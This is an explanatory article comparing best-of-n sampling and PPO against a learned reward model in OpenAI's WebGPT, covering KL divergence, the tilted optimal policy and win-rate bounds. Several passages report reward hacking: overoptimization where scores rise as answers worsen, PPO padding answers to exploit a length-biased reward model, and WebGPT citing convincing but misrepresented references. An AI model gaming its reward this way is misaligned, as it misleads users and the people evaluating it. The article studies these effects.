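# Best-of-n sampling versus reinforcement learning against a learned reward model

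## What are the two ways of optimizing against a learned reward?

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are two ways to get higher-scoring answers from a language model. The scores come from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until a single answer tends to score well. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried both against the same reward model, and best-of-n performed better.

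WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that searched the web through a text-only browser and then wrote a paragraph-length answer with references. Most of its questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One of these questions was why society decided that certain words were "bad". We can follow it through the pipeline as an example, although each training stage actually used a separate set of questions.

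### From human answers to a reward model

First, contractors answered questions by searching, clicking on links, quoting useful passages and writing a response, which took about 15 minutes on average. Nakano and colleagues collected around 6,000 of these demonstrations and trained GPT-3 to reproduce the contractors' commands. This supervised training on human examples is called behavior cloning (BC), and the resulting model is the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is anything that assigns probabilities to possible actions (here, possible answers). This one is the "reference" because it is the baseline for measuring later changes.

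A model trained to imitate its demonstrators has no direct incentive to outperform them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) also points out that it is often much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The next human task is therefore to compare answers. Models write two answers to the question about bad words, each with references, and a labeler decides which is better overall or calls a tie. WebGPT's labelers made about 21,500 of these comparisons, at roughly ten minutes each. They agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the comparisons are noisy even before any network is trained on them.

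To build the reward model, the WebGPT team took the behavior-cloned model, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single number for a question and an answer. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, with $y_w$ for the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. The training loss, in the form that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had used a year earlier, is

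$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

averaged over all the comparisons. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here it turns the gap between two scores into the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first answer. (Equivalently, the score gap is the *logit*, or log-odds, of that chance.) Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. If the reward model puts the preferred answer one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the wrong answer one point ahead, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores back toward the right order. WebGPT treated ties as half a vote each way.

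The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scale has no natural zero. Adding five points to every score would not change the loss, and a score of 2.3 is meaningless without another answer to the same question to compare it with.

### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n draws answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ independently from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward-model score $r(x,y_i)$. The answers differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. In WebGPT they could differ a lot, since each attempt was a new browsing session that might visit different pages. Nakano and colleagues used n = 4, 16 and 64.

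Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model. The 64 answers about bad words come from the same network that would have produced one answer, and the other 63 are discarded. The highest-scoring answer is chosen whether it leads by a hundredth of a point or by three points.

### Changing the weights with PPO

WebGPT, like most early work on human feedback, used a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In outline, the current policy writes answers to a batch of questions, and the reward model scores each finished answer. Another network, the value function, predicts the score. If an answer scores higher than predicted, PPO adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make the tokens in that answer more likely, and if it scores lower, to make them less likely. The updated policy then answers a new batch of questions, and the process repeats.

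"Proximal" refers to a cap on the size of each update. PPO tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. Once that ratio passes a set margin in the desired direction (20% in WebGPT), PPO stops pushing the token until the next batch. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the cases and also covers the best-known successor, GRPO. GRPO uses much the same loop, but drops the value function and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of several other answers to the same question.

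The cap limits the size of each step, but many small steps toward a high score can still lead the policy to write answers quite unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The second safeguard is therefore a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which requires a way to measure drift.

### KL divergence, and what a nat is

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take an answer that the new policy has just written, and ask how many times more likely it is under the new policy than under the reference. Take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the answers the new policy writes:

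$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The result is zero if the two policies are identical. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural, and one nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

An example in a technical post by OpenAI helps show how large a nat is. Suppose someone samples from the reference policy until an answer falls in some chosen set, then returns that answer. The KL divergence of this procedure is minus the log of the probability that a single sample falls in the set. Restricting the model to a tenth of its usual answers (by probability) therefore gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, and restricting it to a hundredth gives 4.6. Ten nats corresponds to about one answer in 22,000. Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, so researchers can put the two methods on one axis. Its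 KL divergence grows only logarithmically with n.

Swapping the two policies changes this quantity, so it isn't strictly a distance, though people often call it one. In the order above, it is largest when the new policy often gives answers that the reference would almost never give. This is sensible because nobody has checked the reward model on those answers.

### What the penalized objective aims at

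Stiennon and colleagues subtracted the penalty directly from the reward, so that each answer earned

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and WebGPT did the same, token by token. They gave two reasons. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training. Averaged over answers, the goal of training is to find the policy that maximizes

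$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the exchange rate: how many points of reward an extra nat of drift has to buy.

This problem has an exact solution, the exponentially tilted policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs almost no machinery. Rearrange the formula to get $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, substitute this for $r$ in the objective, and the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel. What remains is

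$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy. Physicists call the formula for $\pi^*$ the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Dymetman lists several fields that arrived at it independently.

For example, suppose the reference policy has only two answers to the question about bad words, a dull one it gives 90% of the time and a good one it gives 10% of the time, and the good one scores two points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the tilt multiplies the good answer's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 10% to 45%. With $\beta = 0.5$, its probability rises to 86%. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the probability of the top-scoring answer approaches 100%, and as $\beta$ grows, the policy returns to the reference.

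Best-of-6 on the same two answers would return the good one 47% of the time, close to the tilted policy's rate at $\beta = 1$. If the good answer's lead shrinks from two points to a fifth of a point, the tilted policy returns it only 12% of the time, but best-of-6 still returns it 47% of the time because the ranking hasn't changed. In general, the two procedures lead to different distributions over answers, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that for a fixed n there is no general guarantee that best-of-n comes close to the tilted optimum.

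The tilted policy is also an idealization of what PPO produces. PPO moves toward it in noisy steps, with a network of limited capacity, and usually stops before reaching it. Researchers can approximate the tilted policy without training by drawing a large pool of answers from the reference policy and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does with 8,192 answers per question. This is a clean way to study penalized reinforcement learning in theory, but the findings may not hold for an actual PPO run.

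As of 2026 a KL penalty is still standard in training on human preferences, according to Lambert. Many projects that train models on checkable problems, such as mathematics with known answers, have switched it off.

### Where the costs fall, and the common weakness

The practical difference is mostly in when the two methods use compute. Best-of-64 leaves the model's weights unchanged and runs 64 browsing sessions for every question. PPO runs a great many sessions during training (a single iteration took several hours in WebGPT), but then needs only one per question. Nakano and colleagues also tested combining the two, by drawing the n samples from the PPO-trained model instead of the reference policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, argues that best-of-n is better seen as a way to use compute when answering than as a rival to training. It still accepts comparisons with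 PPO in some contexts, since KL divergence can be measured for both.

Both methods are subject to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The reward model is a measure of what people prefer, and best-of-n and PPO both use it as a target. With enough optimization by either method, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is known as overoptimization.

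### Three meanings of "rejection sampling"

The WebGPT paper uses "best-of-n" and "rejection sampling" to mean the same thing, but elsewhere the two terms often have different meanings.

In statistics, rejection sampling is a much older technique, which *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces to a 1951 paper by John von Neumann. It uses draws from an easy distribution $p$ to sample from a distribution $q$ that is hard to sample directly. One finds a constant $M$ such that $q(y)/p(y)$ never exceeds $M$, draws $y$ from $p$, and keeps it with probability $q(y)/(M p(y))$. The kept draws follow $q$ exactly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, applied this to language models, with the reference policy as $p$ and the tilted policy as $q$. Their method keeps an answer with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$,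 where $r$ is the answer's score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates. At their default of $\beta = 0.5$, it keeps an answer one point below the best about one time in seven. As $\beta$ goes to zero, it keeps only the top-scoring answer, so best-of-n is the limiting case.

The third usage of "rejection sampling" involves training. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's chat models, "Rejection Sampling fine-tuning" meant sampling several answers per prompt, picking the one with the highest reward model score, and fine-tuning on the picked answers. This changes the weights, and in later rounds Meta ran PPO on the resulting model. Lambert's textbook uses "rejection sampling" only for this procedure and "best-of-n" for selection without training. It also lists WebGPT among the works that used rejection sampling, although WebGPT used the term for returning the best answers without training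 on them.

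## What did WebGPT test, and what did it find?

Nakano and colleagues ran their comparison on three sizes of GPT-3, with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. At each size they trained a behavior-cloned model, a reward model and a PPO model, and then asked people which answers were better. In the main result, from the 175B models, picking the best of 64 answers improved on the behavior-cloned model by about twice as much as PPO did.

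### How the system answered a question

At each step, the model started with a fresh context and saw only a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current web page, the passages it had quoted so far, its past actions and the number of actions left. It replied with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer using only the question and the quotes it had collected. Nakano and colleagues removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the model couldn't copy answers from those sites.

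For the question about bad words, the 175B best-of-64 system collected five quotes from three websites. It answered that each word has its own history, but that most bad words relate either to things people avoid discussing in public, like bathroom functions, or to insults about religion, skin color, ability or gender. Every citation pointed to the same Vermont Public Radio page. A human demonstrator given the same question wrote about obscenity law and the history of particular slurs. It isn't obvious which answer is better, and the labelers had to make thousands of judgments like this.

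### What the reward model learned from

The labelers did no research of their own. They checked whether each claim was common knowledge or had a reliable reference, then gave an overall rating on a five-point scale. The instructions told them to give the most weight to unsupported information, then to whether the answer dealt with the core question. Training used only the direction of the final rating, so "much better" counted the same as "better".

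The reward model therefore learned to predict which answer would look better supported and more useful to a labeler. That standard is close to accuracy, but a model could also score well by choosing convincing references that misrepresent the evidence. OpenAI reported early signs of this when it announced WebGPT in December 2021.

About 98% of the comparisons were on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). The answers came from various models because Nakano and colleagues reused comparisons they had collected while tuning earlier versions. They used around 16,000 of the 21,500 comparisons to train the final reward models and the other 5,500 for evaluation. Each training stage used different questions, so PPO was never trained on questions used to train the reward model.

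### Setting up the two methods

Best-of-n needed very little setup. The reward model that picked the answer was the same size as the model that wrote it. The sampling temperature was 0.8, which makes the more likely tokens somewhat more likely than they would be at a temperature of 1. For the main evaluations, Nakano and colleagues took more samples from larger models because this used compute efficiently.

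PPO required many more decisions than best-of-n sampling. It started from the behavior-cloned model and trained on 90% ELI5 questions and 10% questions from TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions. An episode is one complete attempt at a question, from the first search to the finished answer. The reward-model score arrived only at the end of an episode, after as many as 100 browsing actions, so it is hard to tell which actions contributed to the score.

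Nakano and colleagues followed each browsing session with 15 answering-only episodes, in which the model wrote new answers from the quotes it had already collected and the reward model scored each one. They tried this because the answering phase explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, despite taking far fewer steps. The added episodes made training about twice as sample-efficient.

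The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.02, so each nat of drift from the behavior-cloned model reduced the reward by 0.02 points. This penalty was weak. At 12 nats it totals 0.24 points, and a lead of 0.24 points raises the predicted chance of winning a comparison only from 50% to 56%. The other safeguard was to stop training early. For the 175B model, Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations to compare a couple of limits on total drift, and they stopped after 18 iterations, at about 12 nats per episode. Each iteration covered about 65,000 steps, where a step is one command or one piece of an answer, so the whole run took roughly 1.2 million steps.

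| Model size | n in the main evaluations | PPO stopped after | KL divergence per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760M | 4 | 19 iterations | 10.5 nats |
| 13B | 16 | 30 iterations | 6.8 nats |
| 175B | 64 | 18 iterations | about 12 nats |

The results for the two smaller models, 760M and 13B, deserve less weight. Nakano and colleagues put less effort into tuning these models and based their drift limits on the 175B evaluations. Because of a bug, PPO at these sizes also used the reward models' unaveraged weights, while best-of-n used a running average of the weights over training. The two methods optimized the same reward model only at 175B.

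### The human evaluations

Labelers preferred answers from 175B best-of-64 to those from the 175B behavior-cloned model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the 175B PPO model. Even four samples were enough for a significant improvement in human preferences, according to OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law*.

Nakano and colleagues also tried the two methods together. They drew n answers each from the PPO model and the behavior-cloned model, used the reward model to select the best of each set, and asked labelers to compare the two winners. PPO's advantage largely disappeared. They therefore left PPO out of the final WebGPT systems, which all use behavior cloning followed by best-of-n.

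On the reward model's log-odds scale, a 68% win rate is a lead of 0.75 points, and a 58% win rate is a lead of 0.32 points. Doubling the number of human demonstrations raised the behavior-cloned model's score by about 0.13 points, as measured by a separate "validation" reward model. If that trend continued, matching PPO's gain would take about two and a half doublings of the demonstrations, and matching best-of-64 would take nearly six, or more than 300,000 demonstrations at 15 minutes each. This is a long extrapolation, because the trend comes from subsets of the original 6,000 demonstrations, but it suggests that getting the same gains from demonstrations alone would take a lot of human labor.

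Two further evaluations tested 175B best-of-64 against people:

- **Human demonstrators.** Labelers preferred the system's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The demonstrators had used the same browser, and the labelers followed the same detailed procedure as for the training comparisons. OpenAI described the factual accuracy of the two as similar.
- **Reddit users.** Labelers preferred the system's answers to the highest-voted ELI5 answers 69% of the time. For this test, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions, to check that the system's success didn't depend on WebGPT's own grading criteria.

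The comparison with demonstrators is more informative than the one with Reddit answers, because many ELI5 questions receive only a few low-effort answers, and Reddit users were often trying to give a simple, original explanation, which WebGPT's training didn't reward. The 56% result also matters because the demonstrators' work was the training data for behavior cloning. A model trained only to imitate people would not normally beat them, although it can if it makes fewer random mistakes than they do.

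### Estimating the missing comparison

Nakano and colleagues reported how each method did against the behavior-cloned model, but not how the two did against each other. A rough estimate is possible if preferences are consistent, meaning that each system has a single underlying strength and the difference in strength sets the log-odds of winning. This is the assumption behind Elo ratings in chess. Subtracting one lead from the other gives

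$$\log\frac{0.68}{0.32} - \log\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.75 - 0.32 = 0.43, \qquad \sigma(0.43) \approx 0.61.$$

Best-of-64 should therefore beat PPO in about 61% of comparisons. This estimate is inferred rather than measured, and it is sensitive to small errors in the win rates. If the true win rates were 65% and 61%, it would fall to 54%. If they were 71% and 55%, it would rise to 67%. Preferences also may not be consistent in this way. Labelers might prefer best-of-64 to the behavior-cloned model for its better sources, and prefer PPO to the same model for its clearer writing. Neither win rate would then be much help in predicting how they would choose between best-of-64 and PPO.

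The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how often PPO would have beaten the human demonstrators. Best-of-64 won 56% of its comparisons with them, which implies about 45% for PPO and 37% for the behavior-cloned model. If these estimates are roughly right, best-of-n took WebGPT past its demonstrators, and PPO alone would have fallen a little short.

### Limits of the result

Random mistakes by labelers probably made the gap between the methods look smaller than it was. WebGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If we assume, as a simplification, that every pair of answers has a truly better one and that labelers make independent mistakes at the same rate, then each labeler is right about 84% of the time. Even a system that was better on every question would win only 84% of comparisons. Correcting for this raises the 68% win rate to about 77% and the 58% win rate to about 62%.

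More recent data suggests that this level of disagreement is inherent to the task. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied modern successors to WebGPT, which search the web and write long reports. Lv and colleagues recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree and had three of them judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed on a pair 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life. Lv and colleagues deliberately made the pairs difficult by keeping only the two best reports for each question.

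**What the labels reward.** OpenAI released 19,578 of the WebGPT comparisons. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used them to train a reward model based on Llama, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta. The reward model picked the human-preferred answer 61.5% of the time, only modestly better than the 55.7% achieved by always picking the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues then ran PPO against this reward model, and the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the improvement came from length, they grouped answers into narrow length bands and compared scores within each band. The overall reward had risen by 0.82 points, but it rose only 0.02 points within bands, about 2% of the total. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. In comparisons judged by language models instead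 of people, PPO with this formula beat the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for PPO with the learned reward.

These percentages don't apply to WebGPT. The Llama model was far smaller and started from general instruction-following training instead of browsing demonstrations, and no people judged its answers. (The match between its 58% and WebGPT's 58% is a coincidence.) But the experiment shows that a reward model trained on these comparisons can measure mostly length, and that training with PPO will then lengthen answers to raise the reward. WebGPT's human evaluations are some protection, because a labeler can mark down a padded answer that the reward model scores highly.

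The size of PPO's gain over behavior cloning depends heavily on how well the behavior-cloned model was tuned. Nakano and colleagues chose that model's sampling temperature and number of training passes using human evaluations and reward-model scores, and this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between behavior cloning and PPO. With less careful tuning, they could have reported a much larger benefit from the same PPO model. The tuning also slightly selected the baseline for high reward-model scores before best-of-n sampling or PPO was applied.

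The 58% figure comes from a single PPO setup, with one KL coefficient and one stopping point. Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations only sparingly for tuning, because these were noisy and expensive. Training conditions also differed somewhat from those of the main evaluations. A tenth of the PPO training questions were trivia, and each training episode had a random limit of between 20 and 100 browsing actions, while the main evaluations always allowed 100. Another setup might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence about PPO as a capable team ran it in 2021 than about reinforcement learning in general.

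Both methods learned from ELI5 questions, so the comparison between them is weak evidence about other kinds of question. The 175B best-of-64 system was less reliable on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. For example, when asked whether wishes made in dreams come true, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 without a browser but worse than people.

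Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-64's extra attempts at each question may explain part of the difference. The 68% and 58% figures therefore compare two complete ways of using a reward model, with very different amounts of compute per question. They can't show which method would do better with the same amount of compute.

### Where PPO still helped

Two of WebGPT's comparisons held the number of samples equal. With one answer per question, the PPO model beat the behavior-cloned model 58% of the time at the largest model size. With 64 answers per question, the two performed about equally well. Nakano and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning gives some benefit when compute at answering time is limited.

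That situation is common for today's research agents, because a single attempt can be long. The best system that Lv and colleagues trained made an average of 39 tool calls per report, so best-of-64 would need about 2,500 tool calls for one question. They used reinforcement learning instead. One model, trained on human preferences, wrote a grading rubric for each question, and a second language model scored reports against the rubric to produce the reward. Training raised the agent's overall score from 41.8 to 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark in which language models grade reports on 100 research questions.

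## How much optimization does picking the best of n apply?

WebGPT's PPO run ended with a KL divergence of about 12 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-64 has no training run in which to measure KL divergence, but a short calculation using only the value of n puts it at 3.2 nats at most. Best-of-64 made the larger improvement with roughly a quarter of the divergence.

### Deriving the formula

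Suppose the reference policy answers the question about bad words many times, and the reward model scores every answer. We can replace each score with a percentile $u$, the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower. An answer at $u = 0.9$ outscores 90% of them. If no two answers tie, an answer from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since by definition a tenth of its answers lie in the top tenth.

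Best-of-n draws n of these percentiles and keeps the largest. The largest falls below $u$ only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the largest percentile, $n u^{n-1}$. The reference policy's density is 1 everywhere, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. For n = 64, this makes the best answers 64 times as likely. Only answers in the top 6% or so become more likely, and a median answer is almost never selected.

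The KL divergence is the average log of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because the remaining integral, the average of $\log u$ over the winners, equals $-1/n$.

The first term, $\log n$, is the KL divergence of a procedure that always returns an answer from the top $1/n$ of the distribution. OpenAI's 2022 post describes this as roughly what best-of-n does. But the best of 64 answers falls outside the top $1/64$ about 37% of the time, so the KL divergence of best-of-n is lower, by almost one nat when n is large.

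| n | KL divergence (nats) | Equivalent to always picking from the top |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1 in 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1 in 6.3 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1 in 24 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 in 370 |
| 60,000 | about 10 | 1 in 22,000 |

Each doubling of n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence, so reaching a large divergence takes a very large number of samples. Matching the 12 nats of WebGPT's PPO run would take about 440,000 samples per question. This is why OpenAI's post describes best-of-n as suitable only for a small amount of optimization.

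The formula doesn't depend on the reward model's scores, so a good reward model and one that assigns scores at random give the same KL divergence at the same n. The KL divergence measures how strongly best-of-n selects, not whether the selection is worthwhile. Best-of-n also leaves the relative probabilities of equally scored answers unchanged, whereas a PPO run can change the policy in ways that don't improve the score. OpenAI's post notes that "not all nats are equal", since best-of-n achieves more per nat than reinforcement learning at small KL divergences.

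### Why the formula is only an upper bound

OpenAI's post gave the formula as exact for distributions with no point masses, where no single outcome has a positive probability. Language models don't meet this condition, because they choose from a finite set of tokens and can write the same answer twice. Many papers still used the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound.

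Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n samples are the worse one, which has probability $1/2^n$. The exact KL divergence is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\log\frac{1/2^n}{1/2} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{2^n}\Big)\log\frac{1-1/2^n}{1/2}.$$

For n = 4, the KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the probability of returning the better output rises from one half toward 1. It can at most double, so the KL divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing.

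The percentile scale helps explain why the error always goes in this direction. When answers can repeat, each possible answer occupies an interval of the scale as wide as its probability. The formula measures the change in the distribution of the winning percentile, including its position within an interval. The user sees only the answer, which shows the interval but not the position within it. Discarding detail can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the KL divergence between the answers is at most the KL divergence between the percentiles.

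The formula is accurate when sampled answers rarely repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no answer has a probability above $\delta$. At n = 64, the error is below 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above one in a million. WebGPT writes paragraphs with citations, and any exact paragraph is normally much less likely than that, so 3.17 nats should be very close.

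The formula is less accurate for short answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. If the reference policy gives the top-scoring answer probability $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence can't exceed $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, however large n becomes.

The KL divergence can approach this ceiling unevenly. In another of their examples, a model has five possible outputs, the best of which has a probability of only one in 10,000. Unlike the formula's value, the actual KL divergence levels off early, while best-of-n keeps returning the second-best output. It rises again once n is near 10,000 and the best output starts to appear among the samples.

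Beirami and colleagues therefore propose an estimate that also uses the winning answer's probability under the reference policy. In their tests the estimate was close to the true value, but they only conjecture that its average is always an upper bound. Soft best-of-n is a variant that picks among the n candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives an upper bound on its KL divergence that exceeds the corresponding tilted policy's by at most $\log 2$.

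The formula can overstate drift but never understate it, so plots that rely on it may make best-of-n look worse than it is. The true curve reaches the same quality at the same or a lower KL divergence.

### Winning by the reward model's own score

Suppose the reward model itself judges a contest between best-of-n and a single answer from the reference policy. The contest involves n + 1 independent answers from the same model, and each is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-n holds n of them, so without ties it wins with probability

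$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this win rate is an upper bound in general, since ties can only lower it. In the example with two equally likely outputs, the win rate never rises above 75%, because half the time the reference policy also produces the better output, resulting in a tie.

For n = 64 the bound is 98.5%, while WebGPT's human labelers preferred best-of-64 only 68% of the time. It is easy to read too much into this large gap, because the 98.5% comes from picking the highest of 64 scores, whereas the 68% depends on whether those scores track what people want. A reward model that scored answers at random would also give best-of-64 a 98.5% win rate by its own scores, but people would prefer its choices half the time.

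Even a very good reward model would leave a gap. The 98.5% figure counts a win by a hundredth of a point as a full win, but a difference that small predicts almost nothing about which answer a labeler will choose. Suppose that the scores for one question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, and that labelers choose between answers with exactly the probabilities that the reward model's training loss assigns to score differences. The best of 64 answers would then score about 1.2 points above the average answer, and labelers would prefer it to a random one roughly 75% of the time. The half-point spread is invented, so the 75% isn't an estimate of what WebGPT should have achieved. But small differences between answers and ordinary disagreement among labelers could account for much of the gap.

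The rest presumably comes from errors in the reward model, and the two win rates alone can't separate these causes. They also can't show overoptimization, since both are for the same n. Nakano and colleagues checked for a related problem with a validation reward model trained on a separate part of the comparison data. Its scores for the selected answers predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. If best-of-64 had mostly exploited quirks of the first reward model that people didn't share, the validation model would have had to share those quirks to agree with people, which is unlikely.

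### How close is best-of-n to the best possible trade-off?

Many policies have a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the reference policy, and some are much better than others. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) asked which policy has the highest win rate against the reference policy at a given KL divergence. They assumed continuous scores with no ties and judged wins by the same reward used to select samples.

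An answer at percentile $u$ beats a random answer from the reference policy with probability $u$, so a policy's win rate is its average percentile. Maximizing the win rate under a KL limit is then the penalized problem from earlier, with the percentile as the reward. The solution is again an exponentially tilted policy, which multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where $c$ depends on the KL limit. Best-of-n multiplies it by $n u^{n-1}$ instead. For large $n$, both policies put nearly all their weight just below $u = 1$, and the weight falls off at about the same rate as $u$ decreases.

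Gui and colleagues' formulas give the following win rates:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate at that KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.46% | 98.46% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is under one percentage point. Beirami and colleagues found a similar match in a model with only three possible outputs, even though the two policies assigned quite different probabilities to those outputs.

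Some other ways of selecting answers have a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with "rewind-and-repeat", which keeps sampling until an answer's score passes a fixed threshold. If the threshold accepts a fraction $w$ of answers, the KL divergence is $\log(1/w)$ and the win rate is $1 - w/2$. At 3.17 nats, the win rate is 97.9%, slightly below best-of-64's 98.5%. But rewind-and-repeat uses less compute, because it needs only about 24 samples on average instead of 64.

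**Average reward instead of win rate.** PPO maximizes the average score, so it matters how much higher one answer scores than another. The optimal policy is then the original tilted policy, with its factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, and how best-of-n compares with it depends on the distribution of scores. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n approaches this policy under strong assumptions: the model chooses each token independently, the reward is a sum of per-token rewards, and answers become very long. If the KL budget of $\Delta$ nats grows in proportion to the length and $n = e^{\Delta}$, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy goes to zero.

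The reason is a kind of law of large numbers. A long answer could reach an unusually high total reward through many different mixes of tokens, but one mix is overwhelmingly more likely than the others. Yang and colleagues show that the tilted policy produces this mix, so both methods end up with it.

Real language models choose each token based on the text before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that the same limit holds without the independence assumption, when each token can depend on a fixed window of earlier tokens and the reward is a sum over neighboring stretches of text.

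These theorems don't closely match WebGPT's setting. They require n to grow exponentially with the length of the answer, while WebGPT used at most 64. They bound the difference per token, so the total difference over a long answer could be large. And a labeler's overall judgment of an answer about bad words isn't a sum of small local rewards, because one unsupported claim can spoil a paragraph. Yang and colleagues' numerical tests are more encouraging for small n. With randomly generated models and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the difference could be larger but stayed below 0.5 nats.

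Balasundaram and Rameshwar also worked out when the match is exact for a single draw. Best-of-n is identical to the tilted policy only if an answer at percentile $u$ has the score

$$r = b + \beta (n-1)\log u,$$

where $b$ is the maximum score. Substituting this into $e^{r/\beta}$ gives a constant times $u^{n-1}$, which is best-of-n's factor. Scores would have to bunch up just below the maximum and thin out exponentially further down. A real reward model has no particular reason to produce that shape, so exact equality is best treated as a special case.

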